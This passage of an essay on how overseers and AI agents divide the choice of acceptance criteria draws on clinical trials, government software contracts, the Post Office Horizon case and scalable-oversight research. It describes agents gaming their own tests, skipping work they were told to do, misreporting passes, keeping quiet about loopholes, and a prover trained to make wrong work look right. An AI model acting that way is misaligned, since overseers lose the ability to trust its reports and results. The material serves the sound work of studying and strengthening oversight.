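The main benefit of approving criteria first is that corrections are cheap. The game maker's ten sprints cost about $20 each on average, and objecting to a proposal costs far less than rebuilding a sprint. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a guide for developers, says that people could have written down most of their feedback on an agent's drafts before the agent started.

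The agent can help find the gaps. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used Codex to look for bugs in heavily audited software such as the Rust compiler. They give Codex a file defining which attacks count as real threats and have it write its own goal, according to the firm's *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026). Before the run starts, they ask it how a lazy model could satisfy that goal and have it tighten the criteria. In the shop, an agent asked the same question might point out that a program could meet the 0.5% ceiling on rejected rows by importing unreadable records as blanks.

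Economic theory suggests that an agent may keep quiet about such gaps. Codex did reveal some of its shortcuts, perhaps because it had nothing to gain in these runs from an easy goal. But it also skipped parts of the code when told to read all of it, so the engineers built a tool to record which lines it had read.

The engineers also found that criteria can be too narrow or too broad. When they gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the type of bug in one sentence, it found many, of which they reported nine. The goal "find bugs in [X]" didn't specify when to stop, so Codex kept finding bugs of no practical importance. When a goal asked for both bugs and thorough coverage of the code, Codex did one much better than the other. The engineers got better results by splitting the code into five areas, giving each its own session,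 and letting a sixth session search anywhere in it.

### Unread lists and shared blind spots

Long lists take a long time to review carefully. At 30 seconds per entry, a person would need an hour and 40 minutes to read the 200 features for the chat site. Some overseers will skim the list, or approve it because it looks thorough. If they approve it without reading it, the agent has in effect chosen the test, even though the overseer signed off on it.

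Osmani nearly made this kind of mistake with finished work. He asked an agent to study competing products and draft changes to his own, read its research, and almost published the changes without looking closely at the code. When he did look, he found they would have complicated the product for little benefit. This is a single anecdote, but Osmani is an experienced user who normally reviews sensitive work closely.

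A reviewing model will read all 200 entries, but it may overlook the same things as the builder. Suppose a proposal omits ten requirements, and the reviewer catches 60% of the omissions it is capable of noticing. If it can notice all ten, an average of four remain. If neither model would think of six of them, the reviewer catches 60% of the other four, and an average of 7.6 remain.

The music program exposed a blind spot that both agents shared. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but not that the music sounded good. People who listened to it thought it was poor.

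AI Engineer reports that the evaluator worked better without seeing the generator's reasoning, which could pass on misplaced confidence. Hiding the reasoning can't remove blind spots that come from the models' shared training. For the Rust bugs, Trail of Bits ran two checks, using a different model for the second, and then had a person review the results. A different model should help, but in the experiment on self-judged training described earlier, wrong answers that persuaded one judge often persuaded judges from other model families too.

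Some requirements are also hard for anyone to state in advance, so approving criteria beforehand doesn't replace reviewing the result. The engineer who built Anthropic's system regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one, even though the evaluator's scores generally rose during the run.

### How well freezing works in clinical trials

Approved criteria protect the overseer only if they stay fixed or somebody notices when they change. Clinical trials have long faced this problem. Researchers choose their own main measure of success, called the primary outcome, such as the share of patients alive after a year. They are supposed to register it publicly before the trial starts, along with any secondary outcomes. They may change the outcomes later, but CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of reporting guidelines, requires them to declare and explain the change when they publish.

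Without such a rule, researchers could measure many outcomes and then call the most favourable one the main outcome. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it works. With 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Real outcomes overlap, which usually lowers the chance, but it would still be far above 5%.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans made before each trial began. In 58 of the trials (87%), the reports had discrepancies that broke the CONSORT rules. Each trial had about 14 planned outcomes, but only 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary outcomes were reported as planned. The reports also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

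Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
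| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The journals decide whether to accept a trial report, so they were in the best position to enforce the freeze. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing journals, but most of their responses were unhelpful. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare a report with its protocol, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* regarded inaccurate register entries as more a problem for those who run the registers. Editors at *Annals* correctly objected that planned outcomes sometimes prove to be wrong, but CONSORT allows researchers to change them openly. Goldacre and colleagues themselves added two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared both.

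The researchers did not judge whether a switch changed a trial's conclusions, and many of the switches involved secondary outcomes, so the 87% figure doesn't show how many trials were misleading. But 13 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies of the same problem. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also looked at the effect on the results, and found that switching favoured statistically significant findings in half of the trials.

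Journals where more trials had public protocols also reported more primary outcomes correctly. This could easily be a coincidence, because there were only five journals and two of them published very few trials. But it would make sense for authors to be more careful when readers can see the full plan.

An overseer of a coding agent can enforce a freeze on the criteria far more easily. If the criteria are in a file, a program can compare the approved version with the delivered one almost instantly and reject any change the overseer hasn't approved. The program can't detect a change in how someone interprets the words. In one hepatitis C trial, a planned outcome was whether patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. When Goldacre and colleagues pointed out that the report had omitted this outcome, the journal's editors instead cited a result from the fourth week of treatment.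 An overseer who approves the criterion "the record button works" has the same problem, unless the criterion also requires a recording that plays back.

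## How software contracts divide the choice

A customer and a supplier who disagree about whether a record button "works" can end up in court, so their contract usually specifies who writes, approves and runs the acceptance test.

Acceptance under a contract has legal effects that a passing test suite does not. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten US federal purchasing rules, treats acceptance as the government's acknowledgment that the work meets the contract. The government becomes the owner of any goods it accepts. If the supplier must deliver them to the government's premises, the government also takes on the risk of loss or damage once it has both received and accepted them. After acceptance, the government can no longer reject the work, though it keeps some rights over hidden defects and fraud. A buyer who is slow to object may also lose the right to reject, because the law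 sometimes treats silence as acceptance.

Both sides therefore care who writes the test. A supplier that writes an easy test can collect its fee for poor work and leave the buyer with the repairs. But a buyer who can set any test, or change it late, can refuse to pay for good work after the supplier has spent months on it.

### A British contract in which the supplier drafts the test

The UK government suggests its Model Services Contract for complex service contracts worth more than about £20 million. In version 2.1, *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023) sets out the rules on testing. The Department for Work and Pensions used these rules in a contract with the supplier Route 101 in May 2025.

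The supplier writes an overall test strategy within 20 working days of the contract's start. At least 20 working days before each round of testing, it submits a test plan containing the success criteria. The buyer must not unreasonably refuse or delay approval, but the supplier must include any reasonable requirements the buyer adds. At least 10 working days before testing, the supplier writes a specification with the scripts, test data and expected results. Testing can't start until both sides have agreed on the plan and the specification.

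These deadlines count back from the testing, so by the time the supplier drafts a test plan, it may have written most of the software and know where it is weak. In that case, the buyer is approving a test written by someone who can already guess the result. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) advises buyers to negotiate the test strategy, and possibly parts of the test plans, during bidding. Buyers have the most bargaining power then because they can still choose another supplier. After signing, a buyer who rejects a test plan may have to go through the contract's dispute process.

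An annex to the contract contains the criteria for the most important milestones, including those the supplier must reach before the service can start. In the Route 101 contract, the software had to pass tests of performance under load, disaster recovery, use in the field and accessibility. Each test had the same criterion, based on the severity of the remaining faults. Level 1 covers crashes, corrupted databases and lost data. Level 2 covers other serious faults with no practical workaround, and levels 3 to 5 cover faults that users can work around or ignore.

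| Faults remaining after the tests | What the buyer does |
|---|---|
| Any at level 1 or 2 | Must refuse the milestone certificate |
| Only levels 3 to 5, but more than the agreed maximum | May refuse, or may issue a certificate on condition that the supplier fixes them |
| Only levels 3 to 5, within the agreed maximum | Must normally issue the certificate |

Under the annex, the buyer fixes how to combine the results, but the supplier proposes much of what to measure and how many small faults to allow. The supplier drafts the test plan, which contains both the agreed maximum and the detailed success criteria. A fault counts only if it breaks a requirement in the success criteria. If the shop used this contract for its database import, a program that strips zeros from postcodes would probably have a level 1 fault, because it loses data, but it could still get its certificate if no criterion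 mentioned postcodes.

The supplier runs the tests. The buyer may send witnesses, who can inspect the documents, log faults and write their own reports, but take no part in running the tests. The buyer may also audit the testing after giving five working days' notice. The schedule doesn't provide for held-out tests, and since the supplier writes the scripts, it knows exactly what each test will check.

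The buyer's main protection is the right to reject work even after it has passed the test. A milestone certificate entitles the supplier to payment, but it doesn't transfer the risk that the work is incomplete or unsuitable. This helps because every contract has gaps. If the shop's parcels started going astray, the manager could reject the program even though it had passed. The guidance tells buyers never to "accept" a service, only to give the supplier authority to proceed.

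The guidance accompanies version 2.2 of the contract, published for use under a new procurement law. Testing has moved to Schedule 10, but the guidance refers to the same paragraph numbers and describes the same division of work. The supplier drafts, the buyer approves and may witness, and the supplier keeps the risk.

### American rules that let bidders propose the standard

US federal agencies can involve suppliers even earlier. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) directs agencies to describe the results they want from a service, not the method. Under *Subpart 37.6*, as it stood before a recent overhaul, an agency could either write the performance work statement itself or publish a statement of objectives and let each bidder propose the work statement and the standards for judging the work. If bidders proposed the standards, the agency had to evaluate whether those standards met its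 needs.

Suppose a city office wants permit applications handled promptly. One bidder might offer to decide 90% of them within five days, and another might offer to decide 95% within three. The office learns something from each offer about what is feasible, and a bidder that proposes an easy standard risks losing the job. That risk gives bidders a reason to promise more, whereas Weitzman's scheme paid factories a bonus for doing so.

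The statement of objectives does not become part of the contract. If the office's objectives mention courteous staff but the winning bidder's work statement doesn't, the bidder has no duty under that statement to be courteous. An agency can check that every proposed standard is reasonable and still miss a standard that nobody proposed.

Agencies could also require bidders to propose a surveillance plan, which set out what work the government would check and how. A bidder could therefore suggest the measure, the level and the method of inspection, but the agency had the final say on all three.

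The overhaul began with an executive order in April 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, told staff at the General Services Administration, a large federal purchasing agency, to start using the new text on service contracts in November 2025. Wakeman (2026), in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, reported the start of formal rulemaking in June 2026. The proposal, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), describes the revisions to Part 37 as making no substantive change to policy.

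Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul* mostly keeps the earlier rules on acceptance tests. Bidders may still propose the work statement and the standards. Agencies must still evaluate those proposals and, much as before, write the accepted standards and the assessment methods into the contract. However, the new rules require measurable standards only "to the maximum extent practicable", while the old rules required them without that qualification.

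The new Part 37 also drops the sentence about bidders proposing the surveillance plan. Koses explains that Part 46 already covers such plans. But Part 46 makes the agency responsible for prescribing the plan, recommends preparing it alongside the work statement, and doesn't mention a bidder's draft. *Subpart 46.4* (2026), the older text of the same rules, doesn't mention one either. An agency can probably still ask for a draft, since nothing in these passages forbids it and contracting officers may authorise inspection methods contractors recommend. The standard inspection clauses did not change, according to GSA.

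### When the government trusts the supplier's own checks

Part 46 also normally requires the government to rely on the contractor to inspect and test small purchases before delivery. A contracting officer can decide otherwise after considering what the goods or services are for, how much a defect could cost, whether the contractor would probably fix defects without a dispute, and how much a detailed inspection would cost.

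If a manufacturer has repeatedly supplied the same item without defects, the government may inspect only an occasional small purchase. It may also accept a supplier's certificate in place of an inspection at the factory if a defect would do little damage, or if, judging by its reputation, the supplier is likely to do good work and willingly fix any defects. The government keeps its right to inspect in either case.

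The rules are stricter for complex items, defined as those with qualities that are not wholly visible in the finished product. Measurements, tests and controls must show step by step, from purchasing and manufacturing through to operation, that such an item meets the contract. The data table that passed 222 tests without a working library behind it would count as complex, because clicking on the finished page couldn't reveal what was missing.

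| Decision | UK model contract | US service contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the criteria | Supplier, except for the main milestones | Agency or bidder |
| Who approves them | Buyer, who may not refuse unreasonably | Agency |
| When they freeze | When the buyer approves the test plan | When they enter the contract |
| Who runs the test | Supplier, with the buyer's witnesses if wanted | Contractor, government or both, depending on the risk |
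| Whether a pass is final | No | Largely, apart from warranties, hidden defects and fraud |

Letting bidders propose standards works best when several compete, but often they don't. The FAR Council reports that about 45% of federal contract dollars in the 2025 fiscal year went to contracts awarded without competition or after only one offer. A lone bidder has much less reason to offer a demanding standard, so the agency has to rely almost entirely on its own evaluation.

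### What makes a checker independent

A buyer who lacks the skill to judge a supplier's tests can hire someone else to judge them. Engineers call this independent verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it meets the user's needs. NASA has a separate programme for this work.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that the checkers, not the developers, choose what to examine and can report problems without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an investigation by cutting its funding.

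The witnesses in the UK contract have some of this independence, because the buyer chooses them and they can report whatever they find. But they watch tests that the supplier designed, so they may never see a case that the supplier overlooked. A fully independent team could write its own tests and find that the postcodes had lost their zeros. Similarly, an AI evaluator that clicks through a program itself has more technical independence than one that reads the builder's account of its tests, even if both run on the same model.

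The number of faults that independent checkers find overstates their benefit, because the developers would have found some of them anyway. If the checkers find 40 faults and the developers would later have caught 30 of them, the buyer gains the discovery of the other ten, plus whatever it saves by fixing the 30 sooner. Finding ten more faults may not justify the cost of a second team on a parking-permit system, but finding even one could justify it on a spacecraft.

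### How the Post Office accepted Horizon

Britain's Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in the late 1990s. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* reports that hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran the branches, later had their lives ruined when they were blamed for shortfalls caused by computer errors. A public inquiry has since published many documents from the system's acceptance. These are better evidence than the testimony because, as Post Office Limited pointed out in its submissions, many witnesses warned that their memories had faded.

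The supplier was ICL Pathway, part of the group that became Fujitsu Services. The contract sorted faults into high, medium and low severity. According to 1999 minutes published by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry, the two sides had to agree a timetable for fixing any medium faults before acceptance, and the procedure for disputes over severity was long and slow. In *ICL Pathway Proposal Acceptance*, the supplier proposed revised acceptance procedures and an expert who could settle disputes quickly.

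Severity therefore mattered as much as the criteria. On 10 August 1999 the Post Office refused to lower its "high" rating for a fault in the training of branch staff, according to a letter in the inquiry's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999). The training had met many of the criteria, but only with a great deal of help from the Post Office's own people. How faults were counted could also change the result. Splitting one medium fault that matched five criteria into five faults risked reducing each to low, according to an August 1999 note from the Post Office Horizon Inquiry.

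The Post Office did not simply take the supplier's word. In a review sheet headed *Horizon Project*, it refused to rely on test results for one criterion and asked to see the relevant part of the design. And on 13 August, Baines (1999), who worked on the commercial side of Horizon at the Post Office, listed four disputed faults that it considered high:

- Training on the branches' accounts was inadequate.
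- Counter computers locked up and needed restarting.
- Scanners were unreliable for some transactions.
- Two versions of a branch's accounts did not match.

The last of these was incident 376. The branch computer recorded some transactions without a required detail, such as a start time. The *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999) explains that the details of those transactions therefore did not reach the Post Office. Suppose a branch recorded £10,000 of transactions, including one of £50 with no start time. The branch's electronic account would show £10,000, but the transactions the Post Office received would add up to £9,950.

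On 20 August both sides agreed that the system had failed its acceptance test. They also agreed to retest only certain parts of it and to limit which faults could count. Five weeks later they signed another agreement, which "deemed" the system accepted as of 24 September with 13 listed faults still outstanding, including all four that Baines had rated high. The Post Office's lawyer, Ostberg, sent this agreement to Baines (Ostberg, 1999, *Documents relating to the Second Supplemental Agreement*).

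The supplier promised only "reasonable endeavours" to fix the 13 faults, even where the detailed plans seemed to commit it to more. National rollout could begin, and the supplier could start earning progress payments, the first originally set at £90 million. Criteria that might have blocked acceptance became conditions to meet afterwards, some by 24 November. If the supplier missed them, the Post Office could postpone the next stage of the rollout.

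The Post Office got some protection in return. Every week it would rebuild the branch accounts from individual transactions and compare them with the electronic accounts. The supplier would pay £228,000 for these checks, plus £229 for each discrepancy, and would cover certain losses that arose before it had installed new software to detect such errors. The checks could stop after four consecutive weeks without finding an error that the new software had missed.

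This is a sensible way to move from an overseer's test to an agent's, but four weeks is a short trial. If the new software missed a discrepancy at random once every eight weeks on average, it would have about a 61% chance of going four weeks without a miss.

Both sides knew that the accounting fault was serious. The supplier had to help the Post Office satisfy its auditors so that the fault would not lead them to qualify their reports on its accounts. Computer Weekly reports that the inquiry's expert witness, Cipione, also singled out incident 376.

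The original test exposed the fault, and the system failed it, but the test did not stay frozen. The Post Office agreed to every change, so nobody broke the rule that only the overseer can relax a test. As in the persuasion model, a strict test protects an overseer only if they can stick to it, and by September a refusal would have delayed a national rollout.

The papers don't prove that incident 376 caused any particular false shortfall, or that a stricter test in 1999 would have prevented the injustice. People at the Post Office later chose to trust the accounts over the subpostmasters. But the Post Office Horizon Inquiry found that both Horizon and its successor sometimes showed gains and losses that did not exist. The inquiry's full conclusions on the early years may add more, but part of its final report was still unpublished in July 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Progress Update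 from Sir Wyn Williams*.

The current model contract would have made this acceptance harder. The buyer must refuse a certificate while any level 1 or 2 fault remains, and it decides, within reason, whether a workaround is practicable. The buyer can also consider the combined effect of many small faults, so splitting one fault into five would achieve less. But the two sides could have rewritten those terms, as they did in 1999.

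The subpostmasters had no say in these decisions. During the live trials, some warned that because of the software problems "a tragedy was not far away". The contract compensated the Post Office for certain losses, but the people who suffered most from the false acceptance were not parties to it. An overseer's approval is weaker protection when other people will be harmed by the overseer's mistakes.

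### What carries over to AI agents

An overseer can divide the work with an AI agent in almost the same way as these contracts do, including keeping the right to reject the result after it passes the test. The overseer can improve on the software contracts by asking the agent for the criteria before it builds anything, as in Anthropic's sprint contracts, so that the agent doesn't write the test around a finished program.

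Many of the other terms protect suppliers from unfair buyers. A supplier has wages to pay, so it needs to know that the buyer can't reject a test plan arbitrarily or add a new test without warning. An AI agent has no money at stake, so its overseer can refuse a plan for any reason and keep held-out tests. The overseer still has reason to be fair, because rejecting correct work wastes computing time and may lead the agent to break something that worked.

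Terms that depend on the supplier's money or reputation carry over less well to AI agents. The UK buyer can charge the supplier for retesting, and the Post Office could claim for some of its losses. If an AI agent delivers bad work, the overseer normally pays for the next attempt too. The company that makes the model has a reputation to protect, but it may never hear about errors in one shop's postcodes.

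Repeated attempts are also much easier for an agent. US contracting officers must discourage suppliers from repeatedly offering defective work, for instance by noting it on their record. A human contractor that resubmits a program 20 times loses weeks and probably the customer's goodwill. An agent can resubmit 20 times in an afternoon, and by the earlier arithmetic on hidden tests, one of 20 bad programs may well pass by luck. The overseer therefore has to limit the agent's attempts, since cost and embarrassment won't limit them as they would a company's.

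A track record can still justify lighter checks. An agent can build one quickly, since it may finish hundreds of similar jobs in the time a supplier takes to finish one. But its developer may replace the model with a new version that makes different mistakes, and the old record is then weak evidence. An overseer who has cut back to occasional checks should resume full checks whenever the model changes.

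Competition may be easier to arrange among AI agents than among suppliers. The manager could ask three models to propose criteria for the import and combine the best of them, at little cost. Three copies of the same model would be less useful because they would probably omit the same criteria. The models also lack a bidder's incentive to propose a demanding standard, unless the manager awards the job partly on the basis of their proposals.

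Witnessing tests is the hardest part to carry over to AI agents. The UK supplier must give ten working days' notice of a test, whereas Anthropic's agents built their whole game maker in about six hours. The contract for one of the build's ten sprints had 27 criteria. If every sprint had that many, there would be 270 criteria, and a person who spent five minutes watching each test would need 22.5 hours. An overseer can have software rerun the automated tests, but some criteria need a person to look at the screen or listen to the music.

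The overseer could instead repeat a random sample of the tests after the agent has reported its results. If the agent has wrongly reported a pass on 27 of the 270 criteria, repeating 20 random tests would expose at least one false report 89% of the time and take an hour and 40 minutes. The agent must not know in advance which tests the overseer will repeat. Repeating tests can only show whether the agent reported its results correctly, so the overseer has to examine the work itself to find a criterion that is missing from the list.

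## Choosing tests for work the overseer cannot judge directly

Examining the work is little help to an overseer who doesn't understand it. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to encrypt the 12,000 customer records but knows nothing about encryption, and so can't write a good test. The agent proposes encrypting every record, decrypting it with the key, and checking that it comes back unchanged. A good program would pass this test, but so would one that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, which a thief could easily decode. To notice this flaw, the manager would need the same knowledge they lacked to write a test themselves.

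Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it as the problem of adequately supervising AI systems that may be more capable than the people judging whether their answers are correct. Several proposals leave the final verdict to the overseer but change who decides what the overseer looks at.

### An opponent that picks the point to check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, so one agent can win only if the other loses. In the shop, a second agent could win by recovering one customer's address from the encrypted file without the key. The manager could compare that address with the original record without knowing anything about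 ciphers. The second agent chooses the test and benefits from making it hard, much like a tester model with a reward opposed to the coder's.

A judge can use a debate to settle a large argument by checking a tiny part of it. Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has 2²⁰ statements, about a million, which is far too many for a judge to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false at each level, and the judge checks only the statement they reach at the bottom. If the original claim is false, there is a false claim at every level, so an opponent that can always find it will win.

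Irving and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. Without debaters, a judge with a realistic amount of time can answer only questions in the class NP, whose answers have proofs short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a classifier which digit an image showed by choosing the few pixels it saw. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the agents could only reveal genuine pixels, whereas debaters who use words can mislead.

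The theory also assumes that the opponent can find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting its argument so that one part is wrong but neither side can work out which. If there are 1,000 parts, an opponent that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the wrong one.

In the paper's own protocol, the opponent gives each part a probability instead of naming the false one. An opponent that suspects an error but can't locate it could give every part a 99.9% chance of being true. If the parts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only 37%. The protocol's guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in these probabilities, so an honest debater needs an argument that doesn't depend on all 1,000 parts being true.

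Cross-examination is another addition to debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from two moves earlier. The copy has no access to the later moves, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

### Whether judges benefit from debate

In early experiments with people, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results from debates in which debaters could quote the text as evidence and judges could question them between turns.

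*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Listening to a single expert argue for one answer gave no such improvement. When several people judged the same debates and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language models serving as judges did not improve significantly as a group under any voting method, even with more judges. The gains for people are encouraging, but individual judges still got more than 40% of answers wrong after hearing both sides.

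Other experiments suggest when debate can help a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two pairings of models without these advantages, debate had no effect, and the judges checked much less themselves after reading a critic's argument.

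Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit with less work, which suggests that the judge gains mainly from learning where to look rather than from the argument that follows.

The two agents could also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they work through their disagreements step by step, and the judge reads the result. The weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate on average than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. These figures come from one pair of old models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation removes the opponent's incentive to find fault, so if both agents believe the encrypt-and-decrypt test is adequate, the manager will hear only that they agree.

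A skilled debater may also win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests this by adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known answers. It points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Rhetoric has little effect when a dispute ends with something the judge can check, such as a decrypted address, but many disputes end with two plausible explanations and nothing the judge can look up.

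### Assistants that help the overseer evaluate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which gives the overseer helpers instead of an opponent. The overseer first trains a simple agent using unaided judgment. That agent then helps the overseer evaluate the work of a second, more capable agent, which helps evaluate a third. For the encrypted records, one helper might try known attacks and another might explain the results in plain language.

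The overseer still sets the criteria, but the assistants choose much of the evidence. If the first assistant never learned to try a certain attack, the overseer will reward ciphers vulnerable to it, and the next assistant may learn from those ciphers that the attack doesn't matter.

The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's job is simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge. Both assumptions are plausible for many tasks. For example, noticing that a bridge design uses too little steel takes less skill than designing the bridge. The first assumption fails for encryption, because almost anyone can invent a cipher they can't break, but only an expert can judge whether an expert could break it.

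The 2018 paper proposes a research direction and reports no experiment on the full procedure. The closest recent evidence is that one critique gives most of the benefit of debate, since a critic that points out errors to a judge is this kind of assistant. The same conditions probably apply here, so an assistant that recognises bad work no better than the overseer does may just make the overseer less careful.

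### Making the solver convince a weaker checker

In a prover–verifier game, the agent that does the work must present it in a form that a weaker model can check. The agent chooses what evidence to present, and the weaker model learns which evidence to accept by training on problems with known answers.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, so the researchers trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They then trained the larger model in a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a deceptive role, writing wrong solutions meant to fool it. They repeated this process. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful role's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive role's,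 so the procedure also produces an agent good at making bad work look right.

The easily checked solutions were less accurate, a loss that later researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by dividing the job between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator rewrites each solution so that a weaker model can check it. The paper proves that the game's stable outcomes are exactly those where the translation is faithful to the original solution and checkable. Its experiments found no loss of accuracy.

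The verifier still has to learn from problems that somebody has already solved. An overseer can use it on similar new problems, but if it learned from arithmetic homework, for example, its verdict on a new kind of cipher would be a guess.

### Approving each step by its expected value

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses cases where an agent takes an early step to make a later reward easier to get, such as writing an easy test and then passing it.

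Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Under *MONA* (2025), training instead uses only

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Here approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the job. Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them:

| Tests written in step 1 | Overseer's approval in step 1 | Reward for passing in step 2 |
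|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training on the final reward favours trivial tests, because it credits the choice of test in step 1 with the reward of 1.0 for passing that test in step 2. MONA trains step 1 only on the overseer's approval, so it favours demanding tests, and it still trains step 2 to pass them.

One of the paper's experiments closely resembles this example. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to solve it, and its reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easier to satisfy. MONA prevented this without the overseer having to detect any cheating.

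The overseer has to judge the tests before seeing how the program does on them. If they approve tests because the program passed them, the final reward influences step 1 again, and trivial tests are rewarded.

An agent under MONA also has no reason to develop a long plan that the overseer can't follow, because it earns nothing extra for the plan's later success. This makes the agent safer, but it also keeps the agent from learning good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The approval also depends on the overseer's judgment, so a manager who mistakenly thinks the encrypt-and-decrypt test is thorough will give it a high score. The MONA paper accepts that an agent may still game a single step, but considers this an easier problem.

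### Treating the overseer's test as evidence

The overseer could instead write the test and let the agent decide how literally to take it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent knows the objective, the setting the designer had in mind, and a list of things the designer might want. It assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good results in that setting, and then applies Bayes' rule:

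P(want | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | want) × P(want)

This formalizes how people fill gaps in incomplete contracts. In the database import, the manager's test compares names and email addresses on a sample of 200 rows. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the manager also cares about postcodes. It assumes the manager chose between this short test and a longer one that covers postcodes. It also assumes the manager is nine times as likely to choose a test that gives good results on the sample as one that gives bad results, and equally likely to choose either if both give good results.

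If no postcode in the sample begins with a zero, both tests give good results on it, so we can't tell from the choice of the short test whether the manager cares about such postcodes. If the sample has many of them, a manager who cared would have seen the damage and chosen the short test only 10% of the time, while one who didn't care would have chosen it 50% of the time. The chance that a manager who chose the short test cares is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

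Damaged postcodes would cost a manager who cares 20 units. Preserving the zeros means rebuilding part of the new database, which costs 5.

| Sample | Chance that the manager cares | Expected cost of damaged postcodes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leading zeros | 50% | 10 | Rebuild |
| Many leading zeros | 17% | 3.3 | Don't rebuild |

An agent that read the test literally would never rebuild, since the test doesn't cover postcodes. Inverse reward design makes the agent careful about anything missing from the setting the designer had in mind.

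The main objection is that the agent's conclusion depends on its model of the overseer. Suppose the manager copied the short test from an old project and never looked at the results. The choice of test is then no evidence about whether postcodes matter, even if the sample is full of leading zeros. The agent should keep its estimate at 50% and rebuild, but its model gives 17%. If the manager reuses the same test on three more such samples, the agent treats each choice as fresh evidence and ends up 99.8% sure that postcodes don't matter.

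*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer implicitly knows what they want and picks an objective that comes close to achieving it. In its method, the agent asks the designer to compare possible objectives, so the test is more like a negotiated one. The manager could answer a question about postcodes in seconds, but the agent can't ask about something missing from its list of what the manager might want. Asking also wouldn't help much with encryption, because the manager couldn't say which attacks the cipher should withstand.

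### Proofs that a program can check

People and language models can both misjudge an argument, but a proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

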